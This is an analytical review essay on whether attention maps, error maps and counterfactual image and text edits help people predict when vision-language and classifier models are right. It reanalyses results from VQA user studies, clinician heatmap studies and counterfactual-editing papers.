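In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) investigated why attention maps mislead people. They measured a map's relevance by its rank correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the same question. Users were more likely to predict that the model would be right when the map was relevant. But average relevance was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so this reasonable strategy couldn't work. In one example, the model's attention covered a dump truck, but the model called it a pickup.

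Training the map to resemble human attention didn't solve the problem, because it made the map look more sensible for both correct and wrong answers. Relevance rose to 0.57 for correct answers and 0.54 for wrong ones.

Ray and colleagues therefore added an error map. They trained a second network to predict when the VQA model would fail, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the image that contributed to a prediction of failure. If the attention map and the error map both highlight the truck, the user should expect a mistake. The table shows how often users correctly predicted whether the model would be right.

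| What users saw | Overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Attention from the most helpful head, and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Human-like attention map, and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The ordinary attention map made no useful difference. In the third row, users recognised many more failures but fewer successes, so the error map had partly made them more suspicious. They also got better at telling failures from successes. Without explanations, users predicted failure 13 percentage points more often when the model was wrong than when it was right. The gap was about 20 points with either combination that included an error map.

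Ray and colleagues reported a 30% improvement, but overall accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. No group saw the improved attention maps without the error map, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The network behind the error maps predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, better than the users who saw its heatmaps did. A short message such as "this answer may be wrong" might have worked better.

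### Comparing the studies

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the studies asked people to do different things.

| Study | Sample | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 280 people | Predict correctness or the exact answer | No significant gain from attention maps |
| Alipour and colleagues | 90 people | Predict correctness | Gain across the explanation groups, significant when the model was wrong |
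| Alipour and colleagues | 40 people | Rank four types of question | Clear gain for one of two models |
| Ray and colleagues | 12,510 predictions | Predict correctness | None from attention alone, about 3 points with error maps |

Only the study with 90 participants found a benefit for judging single answers, and its displays included much more than attention maps. Feedback may also have helped, since those participants could learn over time what a map looked like when the model failed. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because many of the workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study also received it.

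All four studies used models that are now very old, and those that asked people for single predictions hid the model's answer until after each prediction. Hiding the answer is a sensible way to measure a mental model, but in ordinary use people see the answer. A relative who can see both the photograph and the answer "yellow" can check the answer by looking at the bananas. The map would matter more for an image that the user can't easily judge, such as an X-ray.

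### Recent heatmaps, mostly shown to clinicians

Few user studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have shown attention maps from current VLMs to lay people. Most of the recent studies involve clinicians and medical image models. The heatmaps in these studies often come from gradients instead of raw attention, so this is only indirect evidence about attention. The studies still show how professionals respond to this kind of display.

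Clinicians often rate heatmaps well without becoming much more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a gradient-based heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanation were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

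The heatmap's effect is often hard to separate from that of the other information on the screen. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a radiograph, then a heatmap, and then a written diagnosis with the model's confidence. When the AI was right, they did significantly better after the written diagnosis than with the plain image, but by then they had seen both kinds of feedback. The interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows the prediction, confidence and heatmap at once, so it can't isolate the heatmap's effect either.

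Other clinicians disliked the maps or found them too vague. The study most relevant to attention, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), tested an attention-based model for a muscle disease with seven radiologists. They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, and five said they fully distrusted the model. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave the saliency map the lowest average score of the techniques they saw. One said, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Trainee doctors in *Co-Annotator* (2026) wanted two or three marked points with a reason for each, rather than a general heatmap.

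Over-trust is a problem with other displays too. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the relevant area together with a written report. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. The survey had no comparable group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanations increased their trust.

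*Believing without Seeing* (2025) found a more promising result for VLMs, using written explanations instead of heatmaps. It tested whether people could judge a model's answers better if they also saw scores for the quality of its explanation. On one set of visual questions, the best combination of scores increased users' accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%, compared with the explanation alone. Unlike an attention map that highlights the bananas for both right and wrong answers, the scores gave people a reason to doubt some explanations.

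## What happened when a model's attention chose the image edits shown to users?

People learned less from image edits placed using the model's attention than from edits placed using human annotations. Those who saw the attention-placed edits also seem to have learned less than people who saw random examples of the model's answers. The evidence is a single experiment on a small, long-outdated VQA model. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested how well Amazon Mechanical Turk workers could predict the model's behaviour.

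Several members of the team had also worked on the earlier studies in which users looked at attention maps. In this study, the model's attention only determined which part of a photograph a program would remove. Users saw the altered photograph and the model's new answer, but no attention map.

### One round of the experiment

In the main task, people predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly about a new photograph. In the fruit bowl example, a worker would first see the photograph, the question "What colour are the bananas?" and the model's answer, "yellow". The worker would then see two altered copies of the photograph, one without a region of high attention and one without a region of low attention, each with the model's answer to the same question. Finally, the worker would see a different photograph of bananas and predict whether the model would get their colour right.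 A worker who had seen the model answer "yellow" with the bananas removed might reasonably expect it to get the colour of green bananas wrong.

Each worker completed 20 rounds. There were five groups, which saw different things between the original photograph and the test.

| Group | What the worker saw before predicting |
|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing more |
| Random examples | Two other photographs, each with its own question |
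| Human-guided edits | The same photograph with regions removed according to human annotations |
| Attention-guided edits | The same photograph with regions removed according to the model's attention |
| Retrieved photographs | Two other photographs for which the same question has a different answer |

The paper illustrates the difference between edits and retrieved photographs with a picture of a tennis match and the question of which sport is being played. If the model's answer changes to baseball when it is given a retrieved photograph of a baseball game, the model seems to recognise sports. Removing the racket from the tennis picture can show that the answer also changes for reasons that have little to do with the sport.

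The two edit groups differed only in how the region was chosen. In both, the same neural network removed the region and filled the gap. People's annotations only specified where to edit.

### From 634,800 weights to a box

The VQA model divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and turned the 49 cells into vectors. A separate network detected 36 objects and supplied a vector for each. These vectors and up to 30 words of the question made 115 tokens, which went through a transformer with four layers, each with 12 heads. The model chose one of 3,129 possible answers. Each head computed a weight for every pair of tokens, so one question produced 4 × 12 × 115 × 115 = 634,800 attention weights.

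Alipour and colleagues made an attention map by averaging the last layer's weights over its 12 heads and the tokens of the question. They used a threshold to separate regions of high and low attention, and drew a box around each region. Where necessary, they rescaled the boxes so that each covered 10% to 20% of the photograph. A grid cell covers about 2%, so each box was roughly five to ten cells in size.

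They limited the size because the inpainting often left visible flaws. The approach came from Chang, Creager and colleagues, who used it in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) to find which parts of an image would most change a classifier's decision if hidden. They compared filling the hidden area with an average colour, a blur or random colours with three ways of generating content from the surroundings. The most natural results came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second network trained to spot fakes. In a photograph of a fruit bowl, such a network would typically replace a banana with more bowl or table.

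Chang and colleagues also searched for the region to fill by measuring its effect on the classifier's output. Alipour and colleagues adopted the inpainting, but their program picked a region from the map without first checking whether removing it affected the answer.

### How people marked the regions

The human annotations came from VQA-HAT, a dataset that Das, Agrawal and colleagues built to compare where people and models look (*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, 2016). They showed workers a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. Workers dragged the mouse over the photograph to sharpen it. The researchers told them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question.

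Das and colleagues gave workers the answer because an earlier version without it had produced incomplete maps. For example, a worker asked how many players were in a picture might sharpen two, answer "two" and miss the third. To check the maps, a second group tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the version without the answer and 80.0% for the original photographs.

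The dataset covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation image-question pairs, marked by about 800 workers. For the validation pairs, three people marked each picture, and the average rank correlation between their maps was 0.623, so they agreed fairly well but far from perfectly. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) points out that the maps can also contain noise because workers sometimes sharpened irrelevant regions.

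The human maps also tend to be brightest near the middle of the picture. An artificial map that was brightest in the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with them, while the attention of the VQA models that Das and colleagues tested reached 0.25 to 0.26. When the researchers kept only the human maps without this centre bias, the models' correlations fell to between 0.04 and 0.11.

Ray and colleagues found the correlation of about 0.32 mentioned earlier using a model with the same architecture as the one in the editing experiment and nearly the same kind of map. The two edit groups must therefore often have seen different regions removed, although Alipour and colleagues don't report how much the boxes overlapped. The human annotations also contained no information about this model, since people had made them years before the experiment.

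### Predicting whether the model would be right

People tend to expect the model to be right, and someone who always predicts success will score well if it usually is. Alipour and colleagues therefore used normalised accuracy, the average of a group's accuracy when the model was right and its accuracy when the model was wrong. It can also be written as

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = 50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_r - s_w)$$

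where $s_r$ is how often people predicted success when the model was right, and $s_w$ is how often they predicted it when the model was wrong. Someone who always predicts success scores 50%, as does someone who tosses a coin. Only people who can tell the two kinds of case apart score higher.

The table shows the results. The number of predictions comes from the reprint of the study in Alipour's doctoral dissertation, *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision* (2022).

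| Group | Predictions | Accuracy when model right | Accuracy when model wrong | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5,600 | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random examples | 5,580 | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Human-guided edits | 5,630 | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Attention-guided edits | 5,530 | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Retrieved photographs | 2,560 | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

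Human-guided edits beat attention-guided edits by 3.83 points. Over 200 cases in which the model is right 100 times and wrong 100 times, that is about eight more correct predictions by users. Attention-guided edits were only about two points better than showing no examples.

Human-guided edits helped people more than attention-guided edits only when the model was wrong. People who had seen human-guided edits recognised 54.48% of the model's failures, compared with 42.81% for those who had seen attention-guided edits. When the model was right, they recognised this 73.14% of the time, compared with 77.16% for the attention-guided group.

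Part of this difference arose because people who saw human-guided edits were more suspicious of the model. They expected it to succeed 60% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw attention-guided edits, although the model was right in only about 53% of cases in both groups. But suspicion alone would have lowered people's accuracy when the model was right as much as it raised their accuracy when the model was wrong. People who saw human-guided edits were also better at telling the two kinds of cases apart. They predicted success 27.6 percentage points more often when the model was right than when it was wrong, compared with 20.0 points for people who saw attention-guided edits.

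The group shown human-guided edits did better when the model was wrong and worse when it was right, so which group would do better overall in practice depends on how often the model is right. If both groups kept the accuracies in the table, the human-guided group would make more correct predictions only with a model that is right less than about 74% of the time. The man with the fruit bowl would probably still want a relative who notices more of the failures, since checking the bananas unnecessarily takes little effort.

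The attention-guided edits compared least favourably with the random examples, which were two unrelated photographs with unrelated questions. People who saw the random examples did slightly better than the attention-guided group when the model was right, and 3.5 points better when it was wrong. The attention-guided group also recognised fewer failures than people who saw no examples, though that difference could be due to chance.

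### How much could be chance?

Alipour and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, but we can calculate rough ones from the number of predictions. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new participants. For normalised accuracy, it is

$$SE = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a_r(1-a_r)}{n_r} + \frac{a_w(1-a_w)}{n_w}}$$

where $a_r$ and $a_w$ are the accuracies when the model was right and wrong, and $n_r$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of predictions. The human-guided group made 3,005 predictions when the model was right and 2,625 when it was wrong, which gives a standard error of 0.63 points. For the attention-guided group, with 2,942 and 2,588 predictions, it is 0.62. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.89.

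The next table shows the same calculation for the other comparisons. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-guided edits over attention-guided edits | 3.83 | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| Human-guided edits over random examples | 1.53 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
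| Random examples over attention-guided edits | 2.30 | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| Attention-guided edits over no examples | 1.97 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Retrieved photographs over random examples | 2.58 | 1.11 | 2.3 |
| Retrieved photographs over human-guided edits | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.9 |

These standard errors are too small, because the formula treats every prediction as independent. Each worker made 20 predictions, and a careful worker will do better than a careless one on most of them. If *ρ* is the correlation between two predictions by the same worker, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of

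$$\sqrt{1 + 19\rho}$$

With a *ρ* of 0.05, the difference between the two kinds of edit shrinks from 4.3 standard errors to 3.1, and the difference between human-guided edits and random examples shrinks from 1.7 to 1.2. The first difference would fall below two standard errors only if *ρ* were above about 0.19, which seems high for guesses of this kind. Workers may also have seen some of the same questions, which would add to the uncertainty. The dissertation links to the workers' responses, so a proper analysis may be possible.

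The gap between human-guided and attention-guided edits is therefore probably real, but the advantage of human-guided edits over random examples may not be. The smaller differences in the table, including the poor results of attention-guided edits compared with random examples, could disappear in a proper analysis.

The paper's main conclusion, that controlled counterfactual examples teach users more than random ones, therefore has less support than the paper suggests. The evidence for it is moderate for retrieved photographs and weak for human-guided edits, and the evidence from attention-guided edits counts against it. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that edits guided by the model's attention did not significantly help, and that their best automatic edits still relied on human annotations.

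### Predicting whether an answer would change

A second experiment used an easier task. Workers saw the original photograph and the model's answer, then a copy with one region removed, and predicted whether the answer would change. Before predicting, one group also saw two other edits of the same photograph and the model's answers to them, while the control group did not.

The program chose three regions in each photograph: one with the least human attention, one with the most, and one in between that overlapped as little as possible with the other two. It picked two as examples and kept the third for the test. The table shows normalised accuracy, which here presumably averages the cases where the answer changed and those where it didn't.

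| Region removed in the test | No examples | Two edited examples | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least human attention | 54.23% | 62.52% | p < 0.05 |
| Medium | 56.29% | 66.38% | p < 0.01 |
| Most human attention | 62.91% | 66.01% | p < 0.01 |
| All tests together | 61.30% | 66.98% | p < 0.01 |

The examples helped in all three kinds of test, but they helped least for the region that got the most human attention, where people without examples already did best. That makes sense because most people would guess that removing the bananas matters more than removing a corner of the table.

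In the last row, the combined score with examples is higher than any of the three scores it combines, which is possible with normalised accuracy. For example, suppose removing the least relevant region changes 10 answers out of 100, and removing the most relevant one changes 50 out of 100. People who know only these rates predict a change at random in 10% of the first set and 50% of the second, and score 50% on each. In the combined 200 cases, they correctly predict 26 of the 60 changes and 106 of the 140 answers that stayed the same, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 60%. They get credit for knowing that relevant regions matter more, even though they know nothing about the individual pictures. The separate rows are therefore a better measure of what people learned from the examples.

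This experiment doesn't compare the two ways of choosing a region, because all its edits used human annotations. It also had no group with random examples, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing more of the model's answers, which alone raised normalised accuracy by more than four points in the main task.

### Missing measurements

Alipour and colleagues had the model's answer to every edited picture but don't report how often the edits in each group changed that answer, which is the most important missing number. If removing the high-attention box changed the answer in, say, 10% of the rounds and removing the human-marked box changed it in 40%, the two groups would have seen very different evidence about the model. If the rates were equal, something else would have to explain the gap, such as how natural the pictures looked or how easily people could interpret the edits.

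*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) builds its method around this measurement. An image editor alters the features that a vision-language model cited as evidence for its answer, for example by replacing seagulls with pigeons. The method then checks whether the answer changes and whether the new answer fits the edited image.

The inpainting could also have influenced the results, even though both groups had the same network, because some regions are easier to fill convincingly than others. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) describes a useful check from a related experiment, which compared how people and models describe scenes after an object was removed. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second inpainting network of a different type, and the gap between people and models remained. The 2021 study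 used only one network. Alipour's dissertation lists better editing with fewer flaws as future work.

The group with retrieved photographs is harder to compare with the others because it made fewer than half as many predictions, and the model was right in 64% of its test cases instead of 52% to 53%. Its simple accuracy was 71%, against 64% for the group with human-guided edits. But always predicting that the model would be right would have scored 64% in the photograph group and only 53% in the other. Normalised accuracy corrects for these different proportions, but not for any difference in how easy the test cases were to judge. We therefore can't conclude from the 1.05-point gap that people learn more from real photographs than from human-guided edits, or that the two are equally good.

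Finally, the experiment tested only one simple way of turning attention into a map, in one old model, so the result counts only against that combination. In Ray and colleagues' version of the model, the maps' average correlation with human attention rose from about 0.32 to 0.41 when they used the layer that scored best on their measure of helpfulness instead of the last layer. They also built their maps only from the 49 grid cells, leaving out the attention on the 36 detected objects. If Alipour and colleagues did the same, the model could have got the colour from the detected object "banana" while its map showed no attention on the bananas. Choosing better heads or layers, or using a method that includes gradients, might have placed the edits differently.

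## Why might edits guided by people teach users more than automatic ones?

A likely reason is that people can interpret an edit better when it removes something they expected the model to need. No experiment has tested this directly, and the gap in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* has other possible causes. The regions the model attended to may not have affected its answer or may have meant little to users, or flaws in the edited pictures may have distracted them.

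### What an unchanged answer can teach

If the model still answers "yellow" after the program removes the bananas, the man's relative learns that the model may be guessing. If the program removes a corner of the table instead, the relative learns almost nothing from an unchanged answer, because the answer would stay the same whether or not the model uses the fruit.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. After an unchanged answer, the odds that the model guesses rather than looks are

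$$\frac{P(\text{guess} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{look} \mid \text{same})} = \frac{P(\text{guess})}{P(\text{look})} \times \frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{guess})}{P(\text{same} \mid \text{look})}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to be guessing or using the image, and removing the bananas leaves its answer the same in 90% of cases if it is guessing and 30% if it is using the image. An unchanged answer then raises the probability of guessing from 50% to 75%. If the corner of the table is removed instead, the two rates might be 95% and 90%, and an unchanged answer raises the probability only to 51%.

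This would fit the 2021 results, in which people who saw human-guided edits recognised more of the model's failures but not more of its successes. It would also explain how annotations made without any knowledge of the model could be useful. The annotations mark the evidence that ought to matter, and removing that evidence shows whether the model relies on it. However, the explanation assumes that the human-marked boxes covered the evidence more often than the attention-chosen ones, and that the model often kept its answer without that evidence, but the paper doesn't report whether either is true.

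### Rival explanations and a way to separate them

The simplest alternative explanation is that attention highlighted the wrong part of the image. Attention maps from later models often do this, partly because of visual attention sinks. But human annotators could also miss what this model used. When Park and colleagues masked parts of images to detect wrong answers, masking the evidence that people had annotated worked only about a point better than masking the most attended patches.

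Even a well-placed box may leave the answer unchanged, for example if it covers only one of two bunches of bananas. Or the answer may change when the box covers half a banana, part of the bowl's rim and some tablecloth, and the viewer can't tell which of these mattered.

Flaws in the edited pictures are a weaker explanation, because they would have to be worse in the regions selected using attention. People who saw real photographs, which have no such flaws, did hardly better than those who saw human-guided edits.

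Better evidence supports the idea that the human-marked regions matched people's expectations. In the study's easier task, people who had seen no examples already predicted an edit's effect best when it removed the region with the most human attention.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know whether each edit changed the model's answer, which the 2021 paper does not report. They could then compare the two groups in rounds where the answers followed the same pattern, such as those where neither edit changed the answer.

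| Explanation | Do attention-guided edits change the answer? | Gap between groups when the answers follow the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention picks the wrong region | Rarely, although removing another region would | Mostly disappears |
| Other regions provide the same evidence | Rarely, unless the program removes them all | Mostly disappears |
| Viewers can't interpret the region | Sometimes | Remains, and viewers can't name what is missing |
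| Flaws distract viewers | Sometimes | Remains, but shrinks with cleaner edits |
| Viewers didn't expect the region to matter | Sometimes | Remains, even if viewers can name what is missing |

The first two rows need one more test, a search for any region or group of regions whose removal changes the answer. The last three require asking viewers questions, such as what they think the program removed and whether they expected it to matter.

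### How people correct a misclassified image

People and algorithms also differ in what they change, as well as where. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave both the same images to correct. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits from MNIST and another on 20-second doodles of five kinds of object from QuickDraw. The classifiers got 98.9% and 97.0% of the test images right. The researchers then randomly picked 50 digits and 30 doodles from the errors.

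Computer science students saw each image with its wrong and correct labels. They added or erased pixels to "help the program correctly label the image". Forty-two students edited the digits, but only five edited the doodles, in a pilot.

Four algorithms edited the same images. The best known, Min-Edit, searches for an image *I*′ that minimises

$$\big(b_t(I') - p_t\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert I - I' \rVert_1$$

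where *I* is the original image, $b_t(I')$ is the classifier's probability for the target label, and $p_t$ is the probability the researcher wants. The second term adds up the changes to all the pixels, so the method favours images that barely cross the line between two labels. Two other algorithms, CEM-PN and VLK, add terms that keep the result close to the training images. The fourth, Revise, searches among images that a generative model can produce.

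On the digits, people made significantly larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. Revise made larger changes than people on one measure of distance and about equally large ones on another. Half of the 42 students were told to make the smallest possible changes. They made smaller changes than the other half, but still larger ones than the minimal algorithms did.

The next table shows the classifier's average confidence in the edited images, measured over repeated runs with some neurons switched off at random.

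| Who made the edit | Digits | Doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |

When the classifier labelled a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, people edited the doodle by adding rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways a viewer can hardly see, and Revise produced nothing. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make larger, meaningful edits that bring the image closer to a typical member of the correct class.

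They averaged the human edits of each image before making these comparisons. Averaging can't have made the human edits larger, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have made them look more typical than any one person's drawing. The human advantage for digits almost disappeared in another test, where the edited digits were the only training examples for a simple classifier. People's edits scored 50 and VLK's scored 49, on a scale where typical real digits score 100.

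The task also encouraged large edits. Someone who doesn't know why the program misread a 5, but wants it to read the digit correctly, will sensibly draw the clearest 5 they can. The new digit is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which flaw in the original caused the error. A minimal edit is in principle closer to that flaw, but it is useless to a person who can't see the change.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* about a photograph on the border between "smiling" and "serious". They think it is better to change the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone than to make faint changes to unrelated pixels, even though those might be enough to change the label. For the bananas, a minimal edit might tint a few patches until the answer becomes "green", while a meaningful one would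 put green bananas in the bowl.

The 2021 program could do neither because it only removed things, whereas the students in Delaney and colleagues' study added pixels more often than they erased them. The larger edits people make therefore can't explain the gap. Delaney and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone learns more from such edits.

### Human and automatic edits of text

Text allows a more exact comparison because researchers can count the words that changed. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built a program that edits a text to change a classifier's prediction. It masks the words with the largest gradients, and a language model fills the gaps with text that suits the other label. The program then checks whether the prediction changed and searches for the smallest share of masked words that will change it.

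Choosing the words well made a difference. When the researchers instead trained the language model by masking random words, the edits to film reviews grew from 17.3% of the review's length to 25.7%. On a harder reading-comprehension task, the share of edits that changed the prediction fell from 91.5% to 79.9%. Other programs use attention to choose the words. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, describe one called LEWIS that picks words with above-average attention weights.

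Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 film reviews where the human edit had also changed the classifier's prediction. The human edits averaged 14.9% of the review's length, and MiCE's averaged 17.9%. Fluency, measured by how predictable the text is to a language model after the edit relative to before, was 1.01 for people and 0.949 for MiCE, where 1 means no change. However, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that people had changed.

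That overlap looks low, but people don't agree with each other much either. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. For replaced words, the average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both changed divided by the number either changed, was 19.3%. If both editors replace the same number of words, a similarity of *J* means that they share a fraction

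$$\frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{0.386}{1.193} \approx 0.32$$

of them. This is only a rough comparison, since the reviews and editors were different, but MiCE seems to agree with a person about as often as another person does. The low overlap is therefore not good evidence that people and programs choose different kinds of words.

People edit a review to change its meaning, while MiCE edits it to change the classifier's prediction. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, a simple word-based classifier got 80.0% of the original reviews right but only 51.0% of the revised ones, about what guessing would achieve. BERT dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Someone who saw a few of these revisions with each classifier's predictions could quickly learn which classifier to distrust, much as the relative could learn from an answer that stays "yellow" without the bananas.

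Automatic edits can fail because they don't change the meaning. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human and automatic edits as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. Classifiers trained on human edits generally performed better on text from new sources than those trained on edits from a single program. ChatGPT's edits came a close second, and for sexism a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best. The weaker programs, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, often changed too little. For example, Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers" in a sentence about disliking female engineering teachers, which left the sentence just as sexist.

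Sen and colleagues measured what classifiers learned from edits, not what people learned, and the two can differ when an edit fails. They labelled every edited text as if its meaning had changed, so a failed edit gave the classifier a mislabelled example. A person can see that the sentence is still sexist, and learns something if the classifier changes its prediction anyway. The automatic editors are also several years old, so the gap in quality between their edits and people's may be smaller now.

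### When automatic counterfactuals helped people

Automatic counterfactuals have improved people's predictions in several studies, most clearly where the input was a short list of facts. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and colleagues with a simulated app that gives advice on drink-driving. Participants saw some of the app's decisions, then predicted its decisions in new cases. Counterfactuals improved their understanding more than causal explanations or no explanation did. Later work by the same group, cited in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), also found better predictions, with more than 330 participants across two experiments. People found counterfactuals that changed only categories easier to understand than those that changed both categories and numbers.

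Other experiments found no benefit. In one by van der Waa and colleagues, a simulated app advised people with diabetes about insulin. Counterfactuals did not help participants predict the right outcome, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

The evidence for images is thinner. Goyal and colleagues tested 26 people on telling bird species apart. Accuracy rose from 71.1% without explanations to 74.3% with highlighted regions and 77.8% with regions chosen to show what would change the classification, but Delaney and colleagues note that the differences fell well short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw doodles for a classifier to identify. When it failed to identify a doodle, people felt they understood the classifier better after seeing other drawings of the object they had meant, but not after seeing similar-looking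 drawings of other objects. The 2021 study is also positive in one respect, since inpainted edits of human-marked regions helped people predict when an answer would change.

One possible reason for the better results outside images is that the changes are described in words. People who read "one drink fewer" know exactly what is different, whereas people looking at an edited photograph have to work out what has changed and which part of the change matters. This is only weak support for the idea that the attention-chosen edits were hard to interpret, because the studies also differ in many other ways.

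Even a clear change may not teach people much about the model. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw point counterfactuals, which give one set of changed values that would alter the prediction. Another saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each value. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw intervals made better estimates and relied on the AI more often when they had all the information about a house. Point counterfactuals had no significant effect on either.

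Röber and colleagues found a significant difference only between intervals and no explanation, not between the types of explanation, although they call intervals superior. When participants later had to predict the AI's price without seeing it, the closest test of a mental model, no group did significantly better than the control group. Ranges may still be useful for images. A series of pictures in which the bananas turn from green to yellow to brown would show where the answer changes, which a single edit can't do.

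Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 people pairs of edits that would get a rejected loan application approved. People preferred the edit with the smaller total change in only 63.81% of cases. After a second study with 41 participants, the researchers built a model of each person's limits and priorities, which predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy. This is further evidence against treating the smallest edit as the best one, but it concerns what people prefer rather than what they learn. A loan applicant wants a change that is easy to make, and such a change won't necessarily teach people how the model works.

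Letting people choose the edits might avoid the problem of automatic selection. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people used menus to change six parts of a bird, such as the colour of its wing, and watched the prediction and the explanation change. Half found this overwhelming because there were 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and then put it back, as a careful experimenter would. Six participants used the edits to clear up confusion about an explanation. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study can't show whether people would learn how a real model behaves.

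Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can now make much more convincing edits than the 2021 network could. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a visual explanation method to choose the region and a diffusion model to change it. The method resembles the 2021 program, but its edits are meant to change the classifier's decision in a particular way. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users switch named concepts on and off, which might make the changes easier to interpret.

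Bender and colleagues used a simulated user to measure whether such edits are useful. In one test, a classifier meant to judge the brightness of a square had learned to rely on the background, whose brightness usually matched. The simulated user used the edited images to correct the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. This removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors with edits from their own method, but at most 9.3% with edits from any of three earlier diffusion methods. Their edits evidently contained the information needed to find the fault. But the simulated user already knew which features were relevant, so the test can't show whether a person would have noticed it.

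### Natural edits can hide what the model relies on

The edits that people find most natural may be the worst ones for exposing unexpected patterns in a model's predictions. MiCE revealed such a pattern in its film review classifier. In one very positive review, it changed little more than the score at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the prediction became negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 very small edits and found that MiCE changed scores far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. When a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

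A person's revision would probably have hidden the classifier's reliance on the rating. Kaushik and colleagues list changing the rating as one of eight common kinds of edit, and in their example the worker also rewrote the opinion, turning one of the "worst" scenes into one of the "wildest". If the prediction changes after both edits, a reader will naturally assume the classifier understood the opinion.

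Models can also rely on words that no editor would think of changing. Kaushik and colleagues' word-based classifiers treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers never edited either word, because neither expresses an opinion. Their revisions could show a reader that the classifiers were unreliable, but not that the classifiers counted "horror" as negative.

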